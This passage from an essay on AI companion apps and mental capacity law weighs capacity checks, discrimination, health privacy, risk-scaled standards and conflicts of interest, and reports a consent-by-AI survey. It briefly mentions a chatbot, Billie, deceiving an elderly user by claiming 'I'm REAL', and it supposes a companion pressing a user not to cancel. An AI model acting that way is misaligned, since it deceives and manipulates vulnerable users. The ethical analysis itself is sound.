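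Scholten and Gather would keep functional tests but let someone else decide for a person only after support has been tried and has failed. They cite a study in which 83 percent of patients whose wishes were overridden while they were incompetent later approved of the treatment. However, people may be inclined to approve of a treatment once it has worked, and their approval does not show that the assessors had correctly judged who lacked capacity.

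Most of this dispute does not affect a check that leads only to an explanation, because an explanation takes away nobody's legal capacity. Such an explanation is close to what the committee calls support, which can include requiring banks to give information in an understandable form. But the committee also says that support should not depend on a capacity assessment. A companion app could respect that by explaining that nobody will come whenever a user mentions a visit, without first judging whether the user is confused.

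The dispute matters again when a program refuses to carry out a user's decision, such as a payment. The committee's doubts about judging what goes on in another person's mind apply more strongly to a program than to a court, because a judge can hear from the person, the family and a psychiatrist, while the program may have only the chat. If the presumption of capacity protects everyone whose capacity is hard to judge, it would protect most of the people such a program flagged.

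The committee also wants safeguards against undue influence, and it lists deception and manipulation among the signs of such influence. The chatbot Billie's reply, "I'm REAL," was plainly deceptive, and a rule against such replies would not require anyone to assess Wongbandue's capacity.

Instructions given in advance are harder to handle. Suppose Arthur tells the app in January, "If I ever say I'm off to meet Rosie, ring my sister." In May he says he is off to meet Rosie and adds, "Don't ring her." Scholten and Gather would follow the January instruction if he lacked capacity in May. The committee lets people specify when such an instruction takes effect, without a capacity test, but Scholten and Gather think the committee would still put Arthur's present wishes first as long as he could express them. The app could reduce the conflict by asking him in January what it should do if he later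 objects.

### Singling out groups

A company could reduce its work by checking only users who seem likely to misunderstand, such as older people or people with halting speech. Under Part 1 of the Act, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. This rule limits what can be concluded about these users, so it does not forbid checking whether they understand. But a capable 80-year-old woman has good reason to feel insulted if she is tested and her 30-year-old neighbour is not.

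Using statistics to decide whom to question does not remove the difficulty. In Ellis and colleagues' survey of hospital patients, education predicted a correct answer about the chatbot much better than age did, so an efficient screen might question people who left school early. MacIntyre and colleagues distrust this kind of reasoning in medicine. They argue that when doctors treat little education, language barriers or discomfort with hospitals as risk factors for incapacity, they may be recording a fault in their own assessments.

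The best reply is that unequal treatment can be justified, and so not discriminatory, if it has a legitimate aim, rests on an objective difference and is a reasonable way to achieve that aim. Age is not a good reason for checking, because being 80 doesn't mean that a user believes anything false about Rosie. A message about buying a cake for Rosie's visit is a much better reason, and a man of 25 who wrote it would get the same question. Older users might still get more questions, but the company could tell each of them why it had asked.

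Asking every user the same questions can also be unfair. A man who has trouble with language after a stroke may understand that Rosie cannot visit but be unable to type a clear answer. Disability law requires reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments that let people exercise their rights on equal terms. A chatbot could let every user answer by speaking or choosing a picture, so that nobody would have to disclose a disability to use these options.

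### Health surveillance

A note that a user expects a visitor on Sunday records a mistake that one message might correct, whereas a note that he probably has dementia is medical information. It could harm him if it reached an insurer, an employer or a fraudster looking for easy targets. Arthur opened the app for company and never agreed to a medical examination, and he may not want to know the result.

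Some proposals for medicine would collect a lot of personal data. MacIntyre and colleagues imagine capacity tools that analyse social media posts, texts and emails as well as medical records. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) describes a consent program that learns how each patient thinks and alerts a doctor to signs that the patient lacks understanding, free choice or capacity. Hospital patients expect doctors to collect information about their health, and doctors have a duty to keep it confidential. A companion app could build the same profile of users who don't expect it, without any duty of confidentiality.

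Legal protection for inferred health information varies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal a person's health, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection can cover sensitive facts inferred from other data. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies mostly to healthcare providers and insurers, so it usually doesn't cover companion apps. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from other data.

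Asking users to agree to screening when they sign up would not help much, because the screening is meant to find users who do not understand what they are agreeing to, and their agreement means little.

A better reply to the privacy objection is that the company can look for a particular mistake, explain the truth and delete the result, without inferring an impairment. This is still intrusive, because a program has to examine intimate messages for signs of the mistake. But the chatbot already processes those messages to answer them, so the added intrusion depends mostly on what the company keeps and who can see it.

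### Whether the standard should rise with risk

*Deciding for Others* (1989), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, argues that patients should need more decision-making ability when their choice is more dangerous. Buchanan and Brock think a standard of competence should balance respect for people's choices against protection of their well-being, giving protection more weight as the likely harm increases. A patient may therefore need very little understanding to accept a safe, effective treatment but a good deal to refuse it. The English Court of Appeal used similar language in *Re T* (1992), about a woman who had refused a blood transfusion: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

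The philosopher Mark Wicclair disagreed in 1991, arguing that a difficult decision may require more ability than an easy one, but a dangerous decision is not necessarily difficult. A standard that rises with risk also implies that the same person, with the same understanding, could be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it. Critics worry that doctors will use such standards to override choices they dislike while appearing only to judge competence.

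Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* notes that someone may be unable to decide a complex financial question but able to choose what to buy at the local shop. Both theories explain this, since complex financial decisions are usually harder and riskier than everyday purchases, so such examples don't show which theory is right. The table applies the two theories to chatbots.

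| What the user wants to do | Buchanan and Brock: risk raises the standard | Wicclair: risk alone does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a recipe | Hardly any understanding needed | Hardly any understanding needed |
| Have a companion relationship | More understanding needed as he arranges more of his life around it | He needs to grasp the same facts throughout, unless his decisions become harder |
| Send money because the companion asks | More understanding needed for £5,000 than for £5 | He needs to grasp who gets the money and what he will have left, whatever the sum |

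Neither theory supports checking people who want a recipe, unless something unusual comes up, such as a severe allergy. Buchanan and Brock's theory could imply that Arthur understands enough to cancel his companion subscription but not enough to renew it. That sounds odd, but it would do little harm if nobody tested people who cancel. Wicclair's side has good reason for concern, however, because a company would gain by testing them, for example by having Rosie ask, "Are you sure you understand what you'd be giving up?"

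The money transfer shows the disagreement most clearly. Suppose Arthur says, "I know it goes to the company. I just like giving Rosie a present, and I've plenty left." Anyone would accept that answer if he were sending £5. If he were sending £5,000, Buchanan and Brock could ask that he understand the consequences more fully, while Wicclair could accept the same answer if what he said was true.

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress have defended another view, that greater risk calls for stronger evidence of competence, not for more competence. MacIntyre and colleagues similarly say that doctors should investigate more thoroughly when a patient refuses a life-saving appendectomy than when he agrees to have his pulse taken. This seems the best approach for chatbots. A program could let Arthur send £5 without comment, but ask him before he sent £5,000 who would get the money and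 what he would live on. If he answered both questions well, he could send it, however foolish that was. If the required understanding instead kept rising with the sum, there might be some amount for which no answer was good enough, which would in effect be hard paternalism.

However, asking for stronger evidence of understanding could reverse the burden of proof by making Arthur prove his competence before spending his own money. To respect the presumption of capacity, a company should respond to greater risk by checking his understanding sooner and pausing for longer. It should refuse the transfer only if it has evidence that he has misunderstood.

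### Who judges

Arthur pays Rosie's company for as long as he keeps the app, so the company benefits if he is judged to understand it. A recorded "pass" might also protect the company in court. Scholten and Gather explain that people who exercise their legal capacity take on responsibility for certain outcomes and relieve other people of it. A patient who signs a consent form generally can't sue over a complication that the doctor disclosed, unless somebody was negligent.

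An entry reading "3 March: user confirmed that Rosie is an AI" might serve a company in the same way, even though Arthur was expecting Rosie that Sunday. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give the entry, but the chance that it would help gives the company a reason to ask easy questions and keep the answers. A company that feared lawsuits more than lost subscriptions might instead restrict anyone who seemed at all confused.

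The company also has a conflict of interest when it offers support. Scholten and Gather worry about supporters who substitute their own wishes for those of the person they support, and this worry applies especially to a companion that helps Arthur decide whether to keep paying for it.

Clinicians have conflicts of interest too. Surgeons may earn more by operating, and hospitals collect signatures partly to protect themselves. But clinicians work under rules that give patients some protection. In England, a nurse who assesses capacity must have regard to the Act's Code of Practice, and disputes about capacity are decided on the balance of probabilities. East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* explains that someone who lacks capacity and has no family or friends must have an independent advocate for decisions about serious medical treatment or a long stay in hospital or a care home. People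 who disagree with a decision can ask for a meeting or make a complaint, and the Court of Protection can settle the dispute. MacIntyre and colleagues note that when doctors override a patient's choice, the treating physician makes the decision, often with advice from specialists and an ethics committee.

If a companion app judges a user incapable, the user might have only a customer-service form for contesting the decision. EU law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a payment feature might qualify, but it is less clear whether losing romantic chat would.

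Some of these problems have practical remedies. An independent body could write the questions and test them on users. The company could give Arthur a copy of the questions and his answers, so that he or his family could challenge the result. A legislature could specify that passing never waives a claim against the company. Since capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, passing a test in March on what Rosie is should not count as evidence that Arthur understood a payment in June.

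### Whether a company can decline to judge

Companies arguably already assess their users, even if these objections might make them prefer not to. A chatbot that explains rust differently to a child and to a chemist relies on some estimate of what each can follow. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues were able to read a chat model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and economic status from its internal workings. When they changed the estimates, the model's replies changed too. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson would encourage such adaptation, so that one patient gets concrete examples and another gets statistics.

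But adapting an explanation is very different from assessing someone's capacity. A shop assistant who speaks slowly to a tourist has guessed that he may not follow, but she hasn't declared him incompetent, written down his name or refused to sell him anything. A chat model's internal estimates may also be wrong, and they concern broad traits, not whether the user expects a visit. So a company is not entitled to record or act on its program's guesses just because the program already makes them.

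The reply is more convincing as an argument that doing nothing can be morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a moral failure to treat someone who lacks capacity as having it, because that leaves them unprotected. Denying a capable person's capacity is also a serious moral failure, because it takes away their power to direct their own life. A company that never checks avoids insulting the capable widow with a needless question, but it also fails to protect Arthur, who is left waiting with his cake.

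A company could avoid much of this dilemma by removing the riskiest features for everyone, such as invitations to real addresses and requests for money. If it keeps those features and refuses to check whether users understand what they are interacting with, it is choosing to leave the risk with those who misunderstand.

### Attitudes to consent through a program

Experts who favour AI in medical consent generally want a person to make the final judgement. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson propose that a doctor first discuss the patient's goals. A program then explains the treatment, answers questions for as long as the patient likes, and reports any gaps in understanding. The doctor discusses these gaps with the patient and confirms consent. The mental capacity lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, however, object to relying on AI to complete a capacity assessment even if a person checks it.

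*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested what the British public thinks of such a system. In November 2024, 376 adults read about Robin, a patient who needs a diseased gallbladder removed. Everyone read the same GPT-4-written conversation about the operation. The researchers told each participant, at random, that Robin had been talking to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT. Participants then rated the consent from 0 to 100, and said how justified Robin would be in suing the hospital over a complication.

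| Who explained the operation | Agreed that the consent was valid | Would be satisfied with the process | Median support for suing if warned of the complication | Median support for suing if not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% | 10 | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% | 10 | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% | 20 | 81 |

Most people accepted the consent as valid even when a program had obtained it, but far fewer would have been happy with the process themselves, and more than a third said they would be dissatisfied. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their trust in medical advice at 8.4 for doctors and 4.1 for specialised medical AI. One participant nevertheless thought the AI had probably explained things more clearly than a doctor would, although the doctors' words were identical.

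The comparison arguably favoured the program, because Robin had only ten minutes with either doctor on the morning of the operation but could use Consent-GPT at any time in the two weeks before it. A preference for human contact could explain why people still rated the program lower.

The answers about suing bear on whether a record that a user passed the check should protect a company. Participants were somewhat more willing to support a lawsuit when it was the program that had obtained consent, whether or not it had mentioned the complication. One participant blamed the hospital for using the technique at all. If people felt the same about companion apps, they would probably not agree that a user who clicked through a program's questions had accepted all the risk.

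The researchers did not ask participants whether a program should judge if a patient has understood. They assumed that clinicians would still assess capacity, and participants read that the surgeon had checked the paperwork before the operation. Half the participants were 32 or younger, although the researchers describe the sample as representative by age. The oldest participant was 60, and Wongbandue was 76.
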